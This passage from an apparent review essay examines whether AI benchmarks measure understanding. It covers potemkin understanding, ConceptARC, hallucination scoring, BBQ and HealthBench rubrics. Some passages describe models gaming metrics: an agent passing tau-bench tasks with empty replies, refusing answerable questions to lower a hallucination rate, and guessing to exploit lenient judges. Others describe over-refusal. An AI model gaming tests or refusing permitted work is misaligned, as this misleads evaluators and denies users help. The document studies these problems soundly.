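Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, tested this in Llama 3.3 70B by copying the model's internal values from its run on one version of a problem into its run on another, to see where the answer changed. The model appeared to work in four stages: stripping away the story, planning which operations to use, filling in the numbers and calculating the result. Irrelevant clauses disrupted the planning stage, and the disruption involved a small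 set of attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of the text. Strengthening the heads that counteracted the wrong plan corrected about half of the failures without further training.

A model with no method to begin with would be hard to repair this way. The error still counts, because choosing which facts are relevant is part of understanding a word problem. But the finding is evidence against the idea that being misled by one irrelevant clause shows the model's whole process to be imitation.

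Distractions affect people too. Romanou and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment on reasoning by analogy, in which distractions related to meaning harmed people's performance more than purely perceptual ones did. But they did not test people on their own altered questions, so nobody knows how many points a person would lose because of the same typos. If people would also lose four or five points, Claude Opus 4.5's loss of 4.3 does not suggest that it understands the questions less deeply than people do.

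A drop in score on clean paraphrases that people find just as easy as the original questions would be much stronger evidence. GPT-5's 5.7-point drop comes closest, but its 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points, and the model could do almost no reasoning before answering.

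## Potemkin understanding and ConceptARC: checking whether a right answer reflects the concept

A model can answer every rewording of a question correctly and still be unable to use the idea behind it. We expect anyone who can define a haiku to recognise one, and teachers rely on that link when they set exams. In 2025 one research team tested whether the same is true of language models. Another team had models solve grid puzzles and state the rule they had found. Both teams found cases where models answered correctly without the grasp of the concept that such answers would suggest in a person. The puzzle team also found cases where a model stated the right rule and then gave a wrong answer.

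### Why a short exam works for people

A concept applies to countless cases, but an exam can check only a few. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this is enough to test people because they misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku. An examiner therefore needs only enough questions to rule out the usual mistakes.

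To put this formally, let $X$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function $f$ that marks each piece as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $F_h$ the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ for which

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

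Nobody who misunderstands the concept could answer every keystone question correctly, but this holds only for interpretations in $F_h$. A model may misunderstand a concept in a way that no person does, and then it can answer every keystone question correctly and still get other questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

Suppose the only mistake people made about haikus was thinking that the syllable pattern is 5-8-5. A single question about the number of syllables in the middle line would then be a keystone, because any person who answered "seven" would be right about everything else. A model might answer "seven" but still accept any three-line poem as a haiku. No person would do both, so an exam for people would not need to test for that combination.

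Benchmarks still have some value under this argument. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions of the same kind. But the score doesn't show how well the model will do on other tasks that use the same concepts.

### Defining and using 32 concepts

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used a correct definition as the keystone. For each concept, a model also had to classify examples, generate an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

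| Task | Correct answers | Published potemkin rate |
|---|---|---|
| Define | 94.2% | |
| Classify | about 72% | 0.55 |
| Generate | 60% | 0.40 |
| Edit | 60% | 0.40 |

The last three rows cover only concepts that the model had defined correctly. The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on these concepts, except that Mancoridis and colleagues double it for classification. Guessing between "yes" and "no" gives 50% wrong answers, so a doubled rate of 1 means that the model did no better than chance. A classification rate of 0.55 means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong.

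GPT-4o, for example, correctly described a haiku as three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. When asked to complete a haiku whose first line was a blank followed by "man", it filled the blank with "Old". The resulting line has two syllables instead of five, an error too large to blame on miscounting. In another example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then chose "soft" for a line that had to rhyme with "out". When asked directly, it answered that the two words don't rhyme, but it hadn't applied that information to reject its own choice.

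### Models that reject their own examples

A model that fails to apply a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or it may have no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept. In a separate conversation, they showed the model its own answer and asked whether it fitted the concept. For example, a model would contradict itself if it gave "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme (a pair of words with similar but not identical sounds) and then said they were not a slant rhyme.

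GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%, once we undo the doubling that the paper applies here too. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 2% of cases or less. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins come partly from incoherence, but incoherence doesn't explain DeepSeek-R1's failures well, because it failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the edits while almost never contradicting itself. It may have had stable misconceptions, or the tasks may have been hard for reasons other than the concept.

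A more automated test started from MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote related questions, answered them, and then graded its answers in a separate conversation. It also had to write and grade slightly wrong answers, so that approving every answer would not make it look consistent. The models gave the wrong grade in 31% of cases. In one example, a model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong.

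Mancoridis and colleagues describe this result as a lower bound on how common potemkins are, because a model can also approve its own mistakes. But a judge that approved every answer would miss all the deliberately wrong ones and score no better than chance, so a high rate may come from lenient grading rather than a poor grasp of the concept.

### Memorised definitions and difficult tasks

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition doesn't establish understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a further analysis, they required models to classify up to four examples correctly as well as define the concept, and found that models which passed did only modestly better on new examples.

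The post also objects that doubling the error rates makes them look worse. That objection is fair for classification, but the post also halves the figures for generation and editing, which the paper had not doubled. Its table therefore shows models failing about 20% of those tasks when they actually failed 40%.

The more serious problem is that nobody gave people the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues print examples of failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make, and "Old man" is a convincing one. Other tasks were much harder. One asked for a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where no player can gain without another losing), sometimes with no payoff repeated. Many economics students who can define the term would probably get this wrong on the first try. Another asked for a story that showed two psychological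 biases and avoided a third, so a model could fail by including the third even if it understood the first two.

Some of the answer keys also depended on judgement. More than a quarter of the classification answers concerned biases in posts from a Reddit forum called "AmIOverreacting". Three experts labelled each case and the majority label counted as correct, but it is often unclear whether a worried writer is "catastrophizing".

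One could also argue that defining and applying a concept are separate skills. Even so, a good score for definitions didn't predict that these models could use the concepts, which is what most readers of a benchmark want to know. The working definition in the first section requires understanding to hold across changes of task, so these failures are evidence against understanding. The claim that no person would fail in the same way is less well supported without human results.

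### ConceptARC: scoring the rule as well as the grid

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019 to test abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) points out that ARC may be too hard to be useful for some research. ConceptARC's puzzles are easier, and each focuses on one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom".

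Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave ConceptARC's 480 test grids to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to return the finished grid and the rule in words. The team sorted the rules into three groups: those that used the intended concept, those that fitted the demonstrations in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit the demonstrations. On a sample of 192 rules, pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time.

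The models received the puzzles either as text, with a digit for each colour, or as images. The table shows results with medium reasoning effort and access to Python. For text, the shares of intended rules are calculated from the team's published percentages for correct and incorrect grids.

| | Correct grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46.0% |
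| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the puzzles were given as text, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini had found the concept. In one puzzle about overlapping shapes, the solver had to find the shape at the bottom. Claude's rule picked the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This usually works because the shapes on top hide part of the one at the bottom. But a five-by-five frame one cell thick has a density of $16/25 = 0.64$, while a solid four-by-four square with one corner hidden has a density of $15/16 \approx 0.94$. If the frame lay on top of the square, the rule would wrongly choose the frame. Claude still got full marks because the rule gave the right answer on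 all of the puzzle's test grids.

When the tasks were presented as images, accuracy understated what the models had grasped. Gemini stated the intended rule four times as often as it produced a correct grid. Many of its errors came from misreading the picture, such as getting the grid's size wrong or placing an object slightly off. Because every cell must match, these answers score zero, the same as answers from a model that hadn't grasped the rule at all.

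The ranking depends on whether we count correct grids or intended rules. On text, o3 led Claude by more than 20 points in correct grids, but the two stated the intended rule about equally often. When the team ran 48 of the tests three times without Python, o3 again led on grids, by 74% to 61%, but the models were almost level on intended rules, at 60% and 59%. Part of the gap in grids came from formatting, since Claude's score in the main experiment rises from 55.0% to 59.2% if the grader accepts correct grids in other layouts. Most of the rest presumably came from Claude finding the rule but applying it incorrectly.

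### Comparing models with people

People who had done the puzzles as images in an earlier study got 73% of the grids right, slightly less than o3 with text. When they got a grid right and gave a rule the team could classify, that rule was the intended one 91% of the time. For the models working from text, the figure was between 72% and 81%.

This comparison has limits. The earlier study had kept people's rules only for correct grids, so we can't tell how often people found the concept but still produced a wrong grid. The team also couldn't classify about 19% of the human rules. And people saw colours while the models saw digits, which made some shortcuts available only to the models. In a puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini's rule sorted the shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour. Nobody has tested whether people given rows of digits would do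 the same. Beger and colleagues reply that this text format is the right one for testing claims of humanlike reasoning, because others had based those claims on high scores in the same format.

They also ran a small test of how much the digits matter, replacing each one with a symbol such as "?" or "&". GPT-5.2's score on the original ARC puzzles fell by about 14 points in both runs. The puzzles' rules had not changed, so the model had probably come to depend too much on the digits in training.

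### Stated rules and actual methods

A model's stated rule may not describe how it reached its answer. Beger and colleagues checked this by comparing each rule with the model's output grid, and the two matched in more than 90% of cases for every model. A match is good evidence when the grid is wrong in exactly the way the rule predicts. It is much weaker evidence when the grid is right, because the intended rule and the shortcut then produce the same grid. If Claude had found the bottom shape by noticing which one the others covered, and only described it in terms of density, its grid would still have matched the rule it stated. The check therefore can't confirm that a shortcut produced a correct answer, which is the case where accuracy overstates understanding.

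A single rule is also weak evidence of a model's usual approach. For only about 55% of tests did the model's rule fall into the same group in all three repeated runs. The overall percentages hardly changed between runs, so they describe each model's general tendency better than its method on any one puzzle.

### Tests of newer models in 2026

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) combined the two approaches. They gave five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the 400 public training puzzles from ARC. Each model had to solve each puzzle in the usual way and take five extra tests: writing a program for the rule, judging five examples, creating a new example, repairing a faulty one, and working backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way but passed all five extra tests on only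 21% to 58%.

The paper acknowledges that much of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each of five tests would pass all five only 44% of the time ($0.85^5$). To account for this, the team retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, compared with 20.2% of trials with one kind of test repeated five times. Varying the task revealed more failures, but most would have appeared anyway because the model was unreliable from one attempt to the next.

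Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradict a rule they have programmed correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer on another test was wrong, the program and the answer agreed only 21% of the time. But a correct program and a wrong answer are almost bound to disagree, so we learn little from the figure except that such errors occur. Each test also used a new conversation, where the model had to work out the rule again from the examples. It may have found the right rule in one conversation and a different rule in another, which is not quite the same as failing to apply a rule it knew.

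The extra tests ranked some models differently than ordinary scores did. Kimi K2.5 solved fewer puzzles than MiniMax M2.5 (63% against 73%) but passed all five extra tests almost twice as often (39% against 21%). On 50 new puzzles made for the study, no model passed all five on more than 8%. However, most models ran with low reasoning effort, and the team didn't measure how people would do on the five extra tests. It only checked that at least one of two or three colleagues could solve each puzzle in the usual way.

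In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested consistency within a single kind of task. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on ConceptARC's 16 concepts, each with ten test grids instead of the original three, and gave them to open-weight models. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

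If the model either knew a rule perfectly or didn't know it at all, it would have solved all ten grids in 63.5% of the puzzles. If its successes were spread at random, it would have done so in about 1% ($0.635^{10}$). The actual figure is between these, so the model had usually learned something about the rule but couldn't apply it every time. Some of the failures may have been slips in copying large grids. A model that knew every rule and got 95% of the grids right would complete all ten only 60% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues did not grade stated rules, so we can't tell from their results whether a failure came from such a slip or a partly wrong rule.

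Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the models. In Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, produced similar internal patterns even when their rules and layouts differed. At the point in the network where this was clearest, a puzzle was closer to one with the same operation than to one with a different operation in 73% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. Controlling for how similar the grids looked reduced this only to 72%. Grouping by ConceptARC's own concepts was weaker, at 64.5%. The model seems to form some abstractions that hold across puzzles, though they match operations on objects better than ideas like "inside and outside". Mondorf and colleagues have not yet shown that the model uses these patterns to solve the puzzles, and they suggest altering the patterns to see whether its answers change.

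## Hallucination tests: how scoring treats doubt and refusal to guess

Under the working definition in the first section, understanding includes noticing when a concept or method does not apply. For factual questions, the nearest equivalent is noticing that you don't know the answer. Language models often give a plausible but false answer instead, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The team, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that benchmarks are partly responsible for hallucinations, because most give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer.

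### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to ten equally likely answers. Under right-or-wrong scoring, it earns 0.1 points on average if it picks one and 0 if it abstains.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the other 40. The one that abstains when unsure scores 60. The one that always guesses gets 64 right and 36 wrong on average, so it ranks higher even though it gives more false answers. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that if a grader gives only 1 or 0, and always 0 for abstaining, then abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

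They then checked how ten popular benchmarks treat abstention. Nine, including SWE-bench and GPQA, score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a judge model scores answers from 1 to 10, but the rubric suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, but the result fits the review by Bean and colleagues, in which exact matching was by far the most common scoring method.

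Scoring only partly explains why models hallucinate. Models first learn from a huge body of text, and Kalai and colleagues show that we should expect some errors at this stage even if the text contains none. They argue that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. They imagine a test that mixes the two equally and uses the model's own probabilities to classify each statement. The model's rate of false statements is then at least about twice its error rate on that test. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

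Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think it often doesn't because developers want high scores on benchmarks that reward guessing. Their evidence is their survey of benchmarks, which shows what the scoring rewards but not how strongly developers respond to those incentives.

### A penalty with a stated threshold

The proposed remedy is to add an instruction to each question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, because a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

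$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. Answering therefore pays only above the threshold.

With $t = 0.75$, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, apparently a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one with a 90% chance would gain 0.6. In the earlier example, the model that always guesses would fall from 64 points to $64 - 3 \times 36 = -44$, while the one that abstains would stay at 60.

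Some exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream AI benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt them too. They doubt that separate hallucination tests will change much while a cautious model still scores worse on all the other tests.

Poor calibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right, makes these scores hard to interpret. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will answer at a threshold of $t = 0.75$ and lose points. Readers can't tell from a single total whether such a model lacks knowledge or misjudges what it knows. Kalai and colleagues suggest running the same questions at several thresholds. As $t$ rises, a well-calibrated model should answer fewer questions, and at least a fraction $t$ of its answers should be correct. They leave open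 whether existing models behave this way.

The choice of $t$ can also change which model scores higher. Suppose model A answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right, while model B gets 45 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 45. With no penalty, A leads by 60 to 45. At $t = 0.5$, where a mistake loses one point, B leads by 35 to 20. They tie at $t = 1/3$. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but Kalai and colleagues accept that this harm varies too much between users and tasks, so they would settle for a somewhat arbitrary threshold as long as the instructions state it. Model A could then abstain where it was less sure as the threshold rose, and one model might do best at every setting. If the penalty is hidden, the test favours whichever model happens to have the right degree of caution.

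Penalties also make grading errors more damaging. At $t = 0.75$, a correct answer wrongly marked as a failure loses 3 points instead of gaining 1. Suppose the flawed tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified (16.4% of the benchmark) rejected every good patch, and a model couldn't tell which tasks they were. Even perfect patches would then pass less than 90% of the time, so at $t = 0.9$ the model's best strategy would be to submit nothing. A benchmark needs much more accurate tests before it can use a penalty that harsh.

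Scoring answers as right, wrong or "I don't know" is still crude. It treats a date that is one day off the same as an invented court case, and it has no category for a model that asks what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues call this a "false trichotomy" but think it is better than using two outcomes.

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

The analytics firm Artificial Analysis runs the best-known current test that penalises wrong guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An agent built on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models have no tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

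A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the replies into correct ($C$), partially correct ($P$), incorrect ($I$) and not attempted ($A$). With $N$ questions in total, the three main measures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{I}{P+I+A}, \qquad \text{index} = 100 \times \frac{C-I}{N}$$

The index subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of $t = 0.5$. But the prompt leaves out the size of the penalty, and Kalai and colleagues advise against hidden penalties like this. Answering at 60% confidence would raise a model's index on average, but the prompt could reasonably be read as advice to decline.

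The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false. The table shows four models from the 2025 study. Jackson and colleagues give the accuracies, three of the hallucination rates and the top index score. The other figures are approximate and calculated from the formulas.

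| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 49% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |

GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times Haiku's because Haiku declined to answer far more often. Excluding partial answers, 42% of the answers Haiku gave were right, compared with 44% of GPT-5's, so users had little reason to trust Haiku's answers to these questions more. By declining, Haiku spared users many false answers, but it also gave them fewer than half as many correct ones as GPT-5 did.

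A model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing questions it could have answered. Suppose it gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave false answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. If it then declines 20 of the questions it had been getting right, the rate falls to 20 in 60, or 33%, though it still gives 20 false answers. Only the drop in accuracy from 60% to 40% shows that the model has become less useful.

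A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its index would also be zero, which Jackson and colleagues point out would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. It would have resembled the agent that passed tau-bench's airline tasks by sending empty replies. No real model came close, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers, so that a model that answered everything and got half of it right would score 25 instead of 0.

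Newer models still differ widely. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm also changed the test in October 2026. According to its *All evaluations*, version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. This should affect accuracy more than the hallucination rate, because the rate ignores questions that a model gets right.

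The gap between 59% and 4% is too wide for differences in accuracy to explain. Even if Argon had got nothing right, GPT-6.2 Astra would have needed an accuracy above 93% to give fewer false answers. The highest accuracy Artificial Analysis recorded on the earlier version of the test was 67%. But users can't choose between the models from this gap alone, because the choice also depends on how many correct answers each one gives.

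Claude Fable 5.1, the model with that 67%, scored 43 on the index, one point behind the leader, GPT-6 Astra. The 2025 formulas imply that it answered about 24% of the questions wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of around 73%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer nearly every question, had the lowest rate, 1%. A ranking by hallucination rate alone would put MiniCPM5-1B far above Fable 5.1.

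The ranking on the index depends just as much on the penalty. If each mistake had cost 3 points, as it would at $t = 0.75$, the same answers would have given Fable 5.1 a score of $67 - 72 = -5$, slightly worse than declining every question. That score would be unfair, because nobody had told the model to answer only when 75% sure, and it might have declined more often with that instruction.

The companies behind these models compete on much the same mainstream benchmarks, yet some of their models guess far less than others. Right-or-wrong scoring may give developers an incentive to build models that guess, but they can evidently resist it.

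### How judge models treat doubt

Whether a model loses points for expressing doubt also depends on the grader. The instructions for AA-Omniscience's judge give the example of a model asked who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The stored answer is Ginet, but the judge must still class the reply as not attempted, so the model neither gains nor loses points. The rule is defensible, because otherwise a model could list several names and get the point.

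The same instructions are less clear about precision. If the stored answer is 100 million, "100.2 million" counts as correct, but if it is 28 million, "28.1 million" is only partially correct. Version numbers must match exactly, so "1.5" is wrong if the stored answer is "1.5.0". The index scores that answer two points lower than a pass and counts it as a hallucination.

Many judges mark longer answers without any explicit rule about doubt. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a benchmark they built, EMBER, to test how such judges react to epistemic markers, phrases that show how sure the writer is. The judges marked single answers and chose between pairs. Every judge, including GPT-4o, was biased against answers with these markers, especially when the markers expressed doubt. The judges were therefore marking phrasing as well as content,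 and a correct answer could lose credit for admitting some uncertainty. GPT-4o is an old model now, and newer judges may be better or worse.

A bias like this would add to the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. Four of the ten benchmarks they surveyed use a language model as a grader, which they note may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct. A model that guesses when unsure could then gain points both for correct guesses and for wrong ones that sound convincing.

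Marking down doubt is sometimes justified, because a model that adds "I'm not certain" to everything doesn't help users decide what to check. But a judge can't tell from one answer whether the doubt was appropriate. A tester has to collect many answers and see whether those the model called uncertain were wrong more often than the rest. A rubric can also give credit for doubt where experts think a case calls for it, as HealthBench does for medical answers.

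### BBQ: credit for choosing "unknown"

Giving credit for "I don't know" can cause the opposite error. *BBQ* (2021), the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. Each of its 58,492 multiple-choice examples includes an option meaning that the answer is unknown. The benchmark uses ten phrasings for this option, such as "cannot be determined", to stop models from relying on a single word.

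Each BBQ question comes in two versions. In the ambiguous version, the text leaves out the information needed to answer, so "unknown" is correct. For example, a model might read only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then be asked who is strong. The other version supplies the missing facts, and the model should use them. According to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), BBQ's makers proposed reporting accuracy and a separate bias score for each version, four figures in all.

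A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype about men, or it may have missed that the passage doesn't give the answer. A model with a strong stereotype can still choose "unknown" because it identifies the question as one with missing information. It would earn full marks here, but the stereotype might reappear when it writes a story or ranks job applicants, tasks with no "unknown" option.

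The bias score doesn't fully separate these cases either. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for ambiguous questions, where $U$, $S$ and $R$ are the numbers of "unknown", stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers:

$$\text{bias score} = \left(1 - \frac{U}{U+S+R}\right)\left(\frac{2S}{S+R} - 1\right)$$

The first factor is the share of questions on which the model failed to choose "unknown", and the second measures how far its other answers lean towards the stereotype. Suppose one model chooses "unknown" 90 times in 100 and the stereotype the other ten times. Its score is $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. Another model never chooses "unknown" and splits its answers 55 to 45 in favour of the stereotype, so its score is $1 \times 0.1 = 0.1$. The first model follows the stereotype whenever it guesses, while the second favours it only slightly but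 guesses every time, even though the information is missing. Their accuracy differs, at 90% and 0%, but the model with the stronger lean gets the higher mark.

A model that always chooses "unknown" on BBQ would fail every question in the version that supplies the missing facts. BBQ has no similar safeguard against a biased model that reads carefully.

Two studies from September 2026 suggest that careful reading explains much of the difference between models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that ranking models by accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, gave results closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. If BBQ measures bias, the rankings from other bias benchmarks should be the closer match. The average strength of the correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning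 than with bias (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias reported in recent commercial model releases.

They also found that a model's rank on BBQ's gender questions was a better predictor of its rank on BBQ's race questions than of its rank on another benchmark's gender questions. The design of a benchmark therefore affected the ranking more than the kind of bias it was meant to detect.

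*BenchMIRT*, from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, reached a similar result with a different method. It analysed 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using labels for what each benchmark measured. Two main abilities emerged from the pattern of answers, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning. BBQ aligned much more closely with reasoning than with safety, although people usually group it with the safety tests.

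Neither study rules out that BBQ scores contain some information about bias. Strong models tend to do well on many benchmarks at once, and Desai and colleagues did not remove this effect before comparing the correlations. Bias benchmarks also agree poorly with one another, which makes it easier for reasoning benchmarks to correlate more strongly with BBQ than other bias benchmarks do. This poor agreement may arise because bias has several forms that don't go together. Still, a company that reports only BBQ accuracy has given little evidence that its model is unbiased, because better reading could have produced the same score.

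WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge in areas such as biology and computer security. In Ai2's analysis, a model does well if it refuses or fails to provide that knowledge. Models with stronger reasoning tended to score lower, so a weak model could look safe because it didn't know the answers.

Some safety researchers have dealt with this problem by testing for both errors. A model can pass a test of refusing harmful requests by refusing everything, so they wrote over-refusal benchmarks of harmless requests it should accept. Desai and colleagues found that models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal. A high refusal score may therefore reflect a general readiness to refuse, and only the second test can show whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

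## HealthBench: rubrics for context and uncertainty in medical answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tries to give a model credit for noticing a missing fact and asking for it when giving medical advice, which a right-or-wrong test does not do. It contains 5,000 conversations, some with members of the public and some with medical staff, and each ends with a message the model must answer. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who wrote a separate rubric for every conversation. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria in all and quotes OpenAI as saying it selected the conversations for difficulty.

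### From criteria to a score

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive criteria describe what a good answer should contain, and negative ones describe faults. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of each. An answer gains 7 points for saying that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

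A judge model, GPT-4.1, decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. If criterion $j$ of conversation $i$ is worth $w_{ij}$ points, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, z_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(w_{ij},\,0)}$$

The denominator includes only the positive points, so a perfect answer scores 100%. Suppose a parent writes that a toddler has a fever of 39°C and asks how much ibuprofen to give. The right dose depends on the child's weight, which the parent hasn't mentioned. The table shows how three answers score on an invented rubric.

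| Criterion | Points | Gives a dose | Asks first | Asks, but gives a dose anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the child's weight | +8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | +7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Explains that ibuprofen doesn't treat the cause | +5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gives a dose without knowing the weight | −9 | −9 | 0 | −9 |
| Score | | 3/20 = 15% | 15/20 = 75% | 11/20 = 55% |

The rubric rewards the model that asks, as its designers intended. But the third answer gets 55% despite a possibly dangerous dose, because points for good content can outweigh a serious fault. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a competing benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians set the weights without a transparent rationale.

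An answer that gave only the dose would score −45%. HealthBench keeps negative scores for individual conversations and changes only a negative overall average to zero. In OpenAI's published results, GPT-4o scored 0% on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, so its unadjusted average may have been below zero.

### What a yes-or-no criterion records

Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of test software, has a version of *HealthBench* in which about 16% of the rubric criteria concern context awareness, such as asking for missing details. In this version, 594 conversations test whether a model seeks context and 1,071 test how it responds to uncertainty.

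In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe an example in which a user demands the cause of a headache and refuses to give any more information. One criterion gives 5 points if the answer uses "appropriate hedging or conditional responses for uncertain areas". Another gives 5 for answering the question and recommending professional advice. They tested their own company's medical assistant, which replied that it couldn't diagnose a headache from so little information, listed causes from dehydration to infection, and advised seeing a professional. It received the points for both criteria.

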